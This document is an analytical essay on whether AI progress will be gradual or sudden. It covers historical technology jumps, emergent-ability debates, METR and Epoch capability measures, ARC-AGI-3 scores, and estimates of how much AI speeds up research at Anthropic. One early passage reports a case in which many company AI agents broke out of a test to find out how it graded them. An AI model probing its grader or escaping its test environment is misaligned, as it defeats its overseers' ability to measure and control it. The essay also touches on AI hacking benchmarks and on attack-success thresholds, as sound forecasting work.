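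They propose resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think withholding a powerful model from the public gains at most a few months before something similar is widely available, and that governments should spend those months strengthening defences. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic biology products. These measures are sensible and would also help against human attackers.

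But Kapoor and Narayanan also call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They do not expect a smooth transition, and recall a period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Their case therefore shows that misuse could be kept manageable if governments did much more than they are doing, but it gives much less reason to expect that outcome.

AI agents are a further difficulty because they can act in the world before any institution has decided to rely on them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how a test was grading them. They look for a middle ground between seeing such episodes as ordinary security failures and seeing them as a crisis in AI's aims. In *The missing quadrant*, Kapoor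 and colleagues favour many kinds of defence, of which giving AI the right aims is only one.

Good security works against intruders whatever their goals. But these agents belonged to a company that understood the technology as well as anyone and had not meant them to leave the test. It is hard to be confident that less expert firms will keep AI's access within safe limits, particularly when rivals gain an advantage by giving their agents more freedom.

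The fastest adopters of AI may be the laboratories that make it, where the users are experts and the product is mostly software. METR's report on Anthropic is the best-known evidence, though Anthropic commissioned it, as Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

Narayanan answered this kind of worry in September, in a comment on Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does. He expects that even if AI could do every task that people can clearly specify, people would still have to do the vaguer work in between, and would set the pace. He says many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code but deliver only moderately faster. He also suspects that researchers who all rely on similar models will come up with similar ideas. Narayanan does not think people will necessarily remain the bottleneck. He accepts that a fully closed loop,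 in which AI improves AI without people, could upset the balance of control, and he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

His remaining defence is that even an AI that improved itself would face limits outside the laboratory, because it would still have to wait for clinical trials. This argument is strong for medicine but much weaker for some of the most dangerous work, such as hacking, which faces the fewest outside limits. An AI can test its hacking on a computer and learn within seconds whether it succeeded.

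*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, and that a slow start does not make AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan partly agrees. He told his audience in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by self-improving AI. He and Kapoor also describe their forecast as the median outcome, which leaves plenty of room for faster ones.

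In a debate published in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, another researcher who expects slow change, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He still saw around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and the two agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

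## Whether AI abilities rise smoothly or in jumps

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how steep AI's progress will become, but unlike the sudden-jump view, neither forecast depends on AI jumping above its earlier trend. The history of other technologies gives some idea of how common such jumps are, and AI test scores show whether any have happened so far.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts gathered examples of inventions that might have brought sudden progress from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each invention, the researchers chose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical data on it. They extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years early each advance came. They counted only jumps of at least ten years. They also judged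 which jumps clearly departed from the earlier trend, because the data were often too patchy to show what that trend was.

AI Impacts (2019) examined 38 trends and found a clear jump of at least a century's worth of progress in 12 of them. That share, about a third, is at best a loose upper limit for technologies in general, because the researchers went looking for large jumps and describe their cases as probably "heavily skewed" towards them.

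*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind these jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant Victorian steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a new ceramic superconductor.

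Some of these jumps came from steady progress towards a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. Grace points out that someone who had watched the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with missiles. Likewise, AI could get quicker and cheaper at a job for years while still making too many mistakes for anyone to use it. Once its error rate was low enough, it could do the job far faster than people.

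Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as its size, than in other measures. The 16 product features in the study averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. The Great Eastern, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss and apparently never filled its holds. If AI follows this pattern, its general usefulness is less likely to jump than some particular skill. That is only mildly reassuring, because a jump in a single feature can still be dangerous, as it was with the atomic bomb. Over a thousand years, explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight. The first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as any earlier explosive, and this made them important even though they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause the same destruction.

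A jump often marked the start of faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, after the ceramic superconductor, the highest temperature at which any material could superconduct rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

Only two of the trends concerned AI. Neither chess programs nor AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, produced a jump equal to ten years of progress. This is weak evidence against the sudden-jump view, because a much smaller jump would be alarming in such a fast-moving field. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. An overnight jump from one to the other would have been only two years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count.

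The frequency of past jumps is also hard to apply to AI, because Grace's study doesn't show whether to count jumps per year or per data point. It finds about one large, clear jump per thousand years of each trend, which would give AI about a 0.2% chance of one in 21 months. But 1.4% of the new data points were such jumps, and a leading index of AI ability reached a new record 13 times in the 21 months to June 2026. If each record had a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one was about 17% (1 − 0.986¹³).

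The choice of trend line matters just as much. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The same problem arises with AI, because its progress has also accelerated.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

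In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues reported what looked like jumps in AI abilities. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. Scores for such an ability stay close to what guessing would achieve until models reach a certain scale, then climb well above that. Nobody could have predicted the climb just by extending the smaller models' scores.

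*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives an example of a sudden rise on one benchmark. A model with 6 billion parameters (weights) was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion 80% of the time. The rise may look sudden partly because of the choice of models, since the largest was more than thirteen times the size of the next. Models in between might have shown a steep but gradual rise.

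In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might result from how abilities were measured. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the sharp rises appeared on all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer exactly matched the correct one. On finer measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text, performance improved smoothly and predictably as models grew.

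Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column might think the model had suddenly learned to solve the problem, even though its accuracy on each step had merely gone from fairly good to very good.

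This argument is a good reply to the claim that such jumps are unpredictable, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant. A parachute packed with 19 of the 20 steps done correctly may not open. All-or-nothing scoring is right for this kind of work, and the person relying on the result does experience a sudden change. Tracking the individual steps can give warning of that change.

Later researchers have offered other explanations. *Large Language Models and Emergence* mentions the argument that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and that further training makes them better at following instructions, so no new ability need appear. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy questions from hard ones and found that scores on the two groups at first moved in opposite directions as models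 grew. In an invented example, scores across five model sizes are 50, 60, 50, 70 and 90 on the easy questions and 30, 20, 30, 40 and 60 on the hard ones. The averages are 40, 40, 40, 55 and 75, so the overall score stays flat and then rises sharply, even though the scores in both groups change from the start. Wu and Lo used this pattern to predict where the sharp rise would begin.

The dispute isn't over. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, still describes these abilities as abrupt and hard to predict from smaller models. Researchers also found most of the explanations after they had seen the jumps, and explaining a jump afterward is easier than predicting it. Many sudden rises in test scores probably come from smooth underlying improvement, but researchers have to know what to measure to see it.

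### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, avoids some of these problems by using tasks of many different lengths. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

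By this measure, progress has been fast and fairly regular. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, and every 130.8 days since 2023. At the recent rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold each year. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that by August 2025 companies had made several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), without a very large jump. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by then, but it hadn't happened. This is decent evidence against the idea that more computing power alone will suddenly make AI far more capable.

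But the measure has become too imprecise to rule out jumps in the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. That rise would have taken more than five months at the usual rate, so Opus 4.6 seems to have arrived about three months early. However, the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from hardly any progress since Opus 4.5 to more than a year's progress at the usual rate.

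The range was so wide because METR had few tasks left that the best models failed, and had often estimated the human times for the long ones instead of measuring them. Earlier figures also depended on few tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing large conclusions from just 14. It points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but got an estimated horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that four different growth curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

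METR has since made the test harder. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results for a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

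That zero is weak evidence of how far the models are from success. In the 20-step problem, a model that got 80% of the steps right would fail almost every time, and so would one that got 20% right, though the first would be much closer to success. To know which of these the models resemble, METR would need a way to score partly useful designs.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty using results from models tested on several benchmarks. As Globaia explains, the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are informative only relative to one another.

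Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. The change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first one in Epoch's trend, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored about 4 points above the old trend line, equal to about eight months of progress at the old rate. So the biggest recent change in AI began with a small jump, and progress then continued more than twice as fast as before, much as it did with superconductors.

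GPT-4 may have been a larger jump. It scored 126 in March 2023, and Google's PaLM 2-L scored 115 two months later. No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run. GPT-4's lead over PaLM 2-L equals nearly two years of progress at 6 points a year. However, the scores from that period are very uncertain, and the plausible ranges for the two models overlap.

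The latest surprise is smaller. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with an earlier best of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. At the ordinary rate of 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take a little over four months, but Anthropic released the model about two months after GPT-6 Astra. The trend line stood at 168, so the model reached its score about five months early. That score was at the very top of the range where Epoch expected nine out of ten new records to fall.

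METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgement mainly on one test and on information from Anthropic.

But five points is only slightly more than the uncertainty in the index. Epoch recalculates all the scores as it adds models and benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra's score had started at 166 before it rose to 169. The trend may also have become steeper. The top score was about 150 in October 2025 and had since risen at roughly 22 points a year. This fits METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates that change to the same month. A few more records should show whether Fable 5.2 was a small jump or part of a faster trend, but neither would be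 close to the leap that Yudkowsky described.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

Scores on one test, ARC-AGI-3, have risen far more abruptly. The test, made by an organisation called ARC Prize, is a set of small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1%.

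| Model and month of release in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup with more helpful software |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the launch of the test, March | Under 1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | 1.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 1.5%, the best of any model at that point. Opus 5 scored about 162 on the general index, compared with about 158 for Opus 4.8. That 4-point gain equals three to four months of ordinary progress, but Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 was twenty times that of Opus 4.8.

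One would expect this from a test with a narrow range. If an exam contains only long division, a child's mark may go from almost nothing to almost full in the few months when the child learns it. The child has learned something, but the mark greatly exaggerates how much their mathematics has improved. ARC-AGI-3 is broader, since each game has different rules, but all the games mainly require a player to explore, work out the rules and remember them. A model that becomes good enough at this can pass most of the games at about the same time.

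The scores depend heavily on memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it retains between requests. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. A person with only a notepad for memory would probably do badly at an unfamiliar game too.

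In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of these two features on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings. Strands Agents, which makes such software, reported the 99.95% for Opus 5. The company was testing its own product, but the figure is close to what ARC Prize measured for GPT-6 Astra.

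Some of the improvement must come from changes in the models and not only from better software, because scores on the standard setup also rose from 1.5% to 62.7% in about four months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them, which is valuable for a player that can keep only notes. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

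The scores are good evidence that AI can go from useless to excellent at a particular kind of task within months, but poor evidence of a jump in general ability, since the broad index rose only slightly above its trend over the same period.

The software around a model, called a harness, raises a different worry. If we judge capability by what a model can do with a good harness, Opus 5 was already nearly perfect at these games when its leaderboard score was 30%. Anyone who writes a better harness can make an existing model much more useful without training a new one. The sudden gain would come after the developer had finished its safety tests, and someone other than the developer might produce it.

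### What a combined index can hide

A single dangerous skill could jump without much effect on a general index. Suppose an index is the average of 40 tests and normally rises by 10 points a year. If the score on one test jumps from 5% to 95%, the index rises by 2.25 points, less than three months of ordinary progress. Epoch's index is more complicated than an average, but it also gives each model one overall score, so it can't show that a model is unusually good at one thing.

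A single model's scores in different skills can differ as much as the scores of different models. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It got a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. An index can also make a model look better than it is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

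This matters most at present for hacking. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. On the general index, the two models were only 4 points apart when GPT-6 Astra came out. ExploitBench can't measure any further improvement in finding and using software flaws, even a large one.

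## How much AI already speeds up AI research

A perfect score on a hacking test shows how a model could help an attacker. It is harder to measure how much models help the people who build them, and the answer matters to all three views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep setting the pace of research, so AI's help should level off. The fast but continuous view is right only if that help keeps growing. On Yudkowsky's view, an AI close to runaway self-improvement should first multiply the output of the researchers around it, much as Fermi's pile multiplied neutrons.

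*When AI Builds AI* reports on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some people saw AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, while others thought it could take the world by surprise. There was little evidence to settle the matter then. There is a good deal more now, but most of it comes from one company.

### Coding, research and progress

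Figures for how much AI speeds up AI development may refer to coding, to research as a whole, or to progress, meaning the rate at which models improve. Coding is only part of research, which also includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. Progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers.

Suppose coding is 40% of the work and becomes ten times as fast while nothing else changes. The work as a whole then takes 64% as long as before (60% + 4%), which makes it about 1.6 times as fast.

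The effect on progress is even smaller. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of AI research and development is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers work 1.6 times as fast with the same chips, progress goes about 1.3 times as fast (1.6^0.55). The figures of ten times, 1.6 times and 1.3 times could therefore all be true of the same company at once.

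### METR's trials with software developers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on coding with AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on mature open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

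The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The models in this trial are long out of date, and the range of uncertainty ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the slowdown has little bearing on AI research in late 2026. The developers' mistake is more important, because they had just done the work and knew their projects well, yet still got the direction of the effect wrong. That is a reason to distrust any survey in which people estimate how much AI helps them.

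In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer AI tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

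A few missing tasks can hide most of the benefit. A developer might have nine tasks that each take five hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 65 hours without AI and 47 with it, a saving of 28%. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial shows no saving. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably too low for these developers, though it can't say by how much.

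METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the developers in the first trial. The two findings could both be right, since the groups were different people doing different jobs, but the gap resembles the one in the first trial between developers' estimates of AI's effect on their speed and the measured effect. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

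### Anthropic's figures on code

None of these trials took place inside a leading AI laboratory, where the tools are better and the users more expert. OpenAI has published little about how much AI speeds up its own research, and much less than Anthropic has. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said its coding model Codex 5.3 helped develop itself, but Altman put no number on the speed-up he spoke of in February.

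According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic obtained the figure by counting lines, and it calls the result "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold increase would mean for research as a whole, using this formula:

research speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

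If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the answer is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The formula accounts for people writing more code when it becomes easier to write, and for each extra piece being worth less to them. Kwa also points out that researchers cannot be combining code and other work in fixed proportions. If they were, and coding had taken half their time, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code, because the other work would then have filled the whole day.

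The weak point of this estimate is that it relies on counting lines of code. In METR's first trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although the plausible range was wide. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code to the same extent, the company's real output has risen about 4.4 times and research is only about twice as fast. Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa mentions METR staff who have AI redo all of a project's statistics for one check. Longer code is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since Anthropic's output per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and AI was probably writing most of the code throughout. Kwa estimates that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

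Anthropic's staff give higher figures. In a March 2026 internal survey, their median estimate was that AI had raised output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reasonably asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. Cotra reports that informal estimates from staff had reached about 12 times by the autumn.

The first METR trial gives a crude way to discount such answers. Developers in the trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Reducing Anthropic's fourfold figure by the same factor gives about 2.7, which is close to the result of Kwa's formula. But nobody knows whether people at Anthropic overestimate more or less than those developers did.

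### Anthropic's official assessments

Anthropic has to estimate how much AI speeds up its research overall because its safety policy sets a threshold for this. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. During 2026, Anthropic quickly came closer to saying it had reached this threshold.

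In April, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Kwa quotes the company as adding that AI was helping mainly with engineering, not with research judgement. Mythos Preview was a big advance, and according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic credited it to human efforts without sharing details. Rapid progress at a company that uses many AI agents is therefore not necessarily due to the agents.

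Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

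In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. At the start of November, Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company may be reluctant to announce that it has crossed its own warning threshold, but it may also want investors to hear that its research is accelerating. Outside scrutiny is valuable because it is hard to say which way these incentives bias the numbers.

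### METR's estimate for Anthropic

That scrutiny produced the estimate that the AI Futures Project relies on. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. A small team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewed about fifteen people, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

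METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If we treat the acceleration as a doubling and attribute 80% of it to AI in multiplicative terms, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8), the same figure Lifland and colleagues use.

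The acceleration appears only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Outsiders who track only released models could miss an acceleration while it is happening.

The estimate could be wrong in several ways:

- **The old rate.** A speed-up is a ratio, so it is too high if the earlier period was unusually slow. An index that gained 20 points last year has doubled its pace if it used to gain 10 a year, but has gone only 1.4 times as fast if it used to gain 14.
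- **The choice of models.** METR gets 1.4 instead of 1.9 when it includes models from all developers. Earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's own contribution is only about 1.3 times. Other choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- **The cause.** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. But nobody can run a second Anthropic without AI for comparison, as METR did task by task with its developers, so the 80% is a judgement.
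- **The tests.** The figures cover well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on many of the tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, which laboratories have deliberately targeted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing the redactions. These disclosures are to METR's credit, and its report is still the best published evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration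 over the next year, but readers have to take that finding largely on faith.

If progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra divides progress into two sources, better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute 5 points a year. If compute still contributes 5 and the total has risen to 20, software must now contribute 15, three times as much as before. Labour must speed up by more than software progress does, because researchers share a limited supply of chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and chips matter equally, so the labour speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up. Software progress that is two to three times as fast then requires labour to be four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times by now, since the easier ideas have already been found. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa uses, requires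 labour to be only about 3.5 times as fast for the same doubling. So even people who accept METR's estimate can disagree by a factor of three about how much AI speeds up an individual researcher.

### Whether AI can supply the ideas

Better engineering alone could not keep research accelerating for long, because someone would still have to decide what to build. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can also produce new ideas. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is one example. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the start-up Physical Superintelligence also used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The models could not have copied these proofs from their training data, because the proofs did not exist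 yet.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have about an even chance of completing software tasks that take people years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed little new thinking. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, the tasks would have to be ones that take people only hours or days. AI research resembles this work in some respects. For example, a researcher who wants a training program to run faster can time it, and an agent can try hundreds of versions overnight.

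Much of the rest of AI research differs from mathematics because a failed proof costs almost nothing, while a failed training run may cost millions of dollars. Suppose an AI has 1,000 ideas, each with a 1% chance of being a breakthrough. In mathematics, it can try them all and will almost certainly find at least one that works. A laboratory that can afford to test only ten at full scale has about a 10% chance of finding one (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and generating ideas ten times as fast would not raise that chance. If the AI could pick out ideas with a 10% chance each, the laboratory's chance would rise to about 65%. This is why forecasters care so much about research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas, and why proving a famous theorem is less relevant to AI research than it first appears.

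Research judgement also seems to be AI's weakest area so far, judging by the papers that expert reviewers rejected and the test designs that METR could not use. METR concluded that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers there described "signs of life".

A general index may be slow to show a change in how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a model that Anthropic kept for internal use. The model was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the company's index, about a month of progress, but it scored much higher on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers.

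### What would favour each view

Whether the speed-up is growing matters more than its size. If AI doubles the pace of progress and the pace then stays constant, each year brings as much progress as two years did before, which is fast but not an explosion. The table compares that with a speed-up that starts at two times the old pace and doubles every six months.

| Time from now | Old-rate years of progress if the speed-up stays at 2 | If it doubles every six months |
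|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4.3 |
| 18 months | 3 | 10 |
| 2 years | 4 | 22 |

The two paths are hard to tell apart at first. An index that used to gain 14 points a year would gain 7 points a quarter at twice that pace and 10.5 at three times. The difference is about as large as the uncertainty in a single model's score, so it would take two or three quarters to be reasonably sure which was happening.

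The fast but continuous view would gain a lot of support if the speed-up from AI reached a factor of 3 by the middle of 2027 and was still rising at the end of the year, especially if the gains extended to work that is hard to check. If the speed-up stayed at 2 or below until the end of 2027 while models kept improving, that would suggest that people or chips limit the pace, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their main argument could still hold if the figure were higher, because it is about the world outside the laboratory, but they would lose their reason for thinking that progress inside the laboratory is slow too.

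The sudden-jump view is the hardest to test this way. If the speed-up rose from 2 to 20 within a few weeks of a single new model, that would strongly support the view. If it stayed at 2 for years, that would be only slight evidence against it, because Yudkowsky expects ordinary trends before the jump. A smooth climb past 10, with AI doing nearly all the research, would be much stronger evidence against it, because the conditions for runaway self-improvement would have been in place without producing a jump.

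## Whether a steady rise in skill can bring a sudden rise in harm

AI could become dangerous quickly through a threshold effect, even if AI research never sped up again. Many harmful tasks require many steps, and an AI that improves by the same amount each year may fail at such a task for years and then start to succeed often.

### Many attempts at one task

An AI that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time finishes the whole task only about 1% of the time. Nobody would employ a person with that record. But a criminal with a computer can let the AI try again, and may need only one success. If p is the chance of getting each step right and the criminal can make 1,000 attempts, then:

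chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p^20)^1,000

| Success per step (p) | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 4% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 55% |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | Nearly 100% |

If p rises by 10 percentage points a year, the criminal goes from almost no chance of success to near certainty in three years, with most of the change in the last two. Testers could easily miss this. If they gave the AI ten attempts in the year when p was 70%, there would be a 99% chance that all ten failed, even though the criminal would already have a better than even chance of success.

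The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. Real attempts often fail for a shared reason. If there is a 50% chance that the target has no weakness the AI could use, the chance of success can't exceed 50%, however often the AI tries. Later attempts can also build on earlier ones. If the AI can keep its progress and repeat only the step that failed, with a 60% chance of success at each of the 20 steps, it would finish after about 33 tries at single steps (20 ÷ 0.6) instead of about 27,000 attempts at the whole task.

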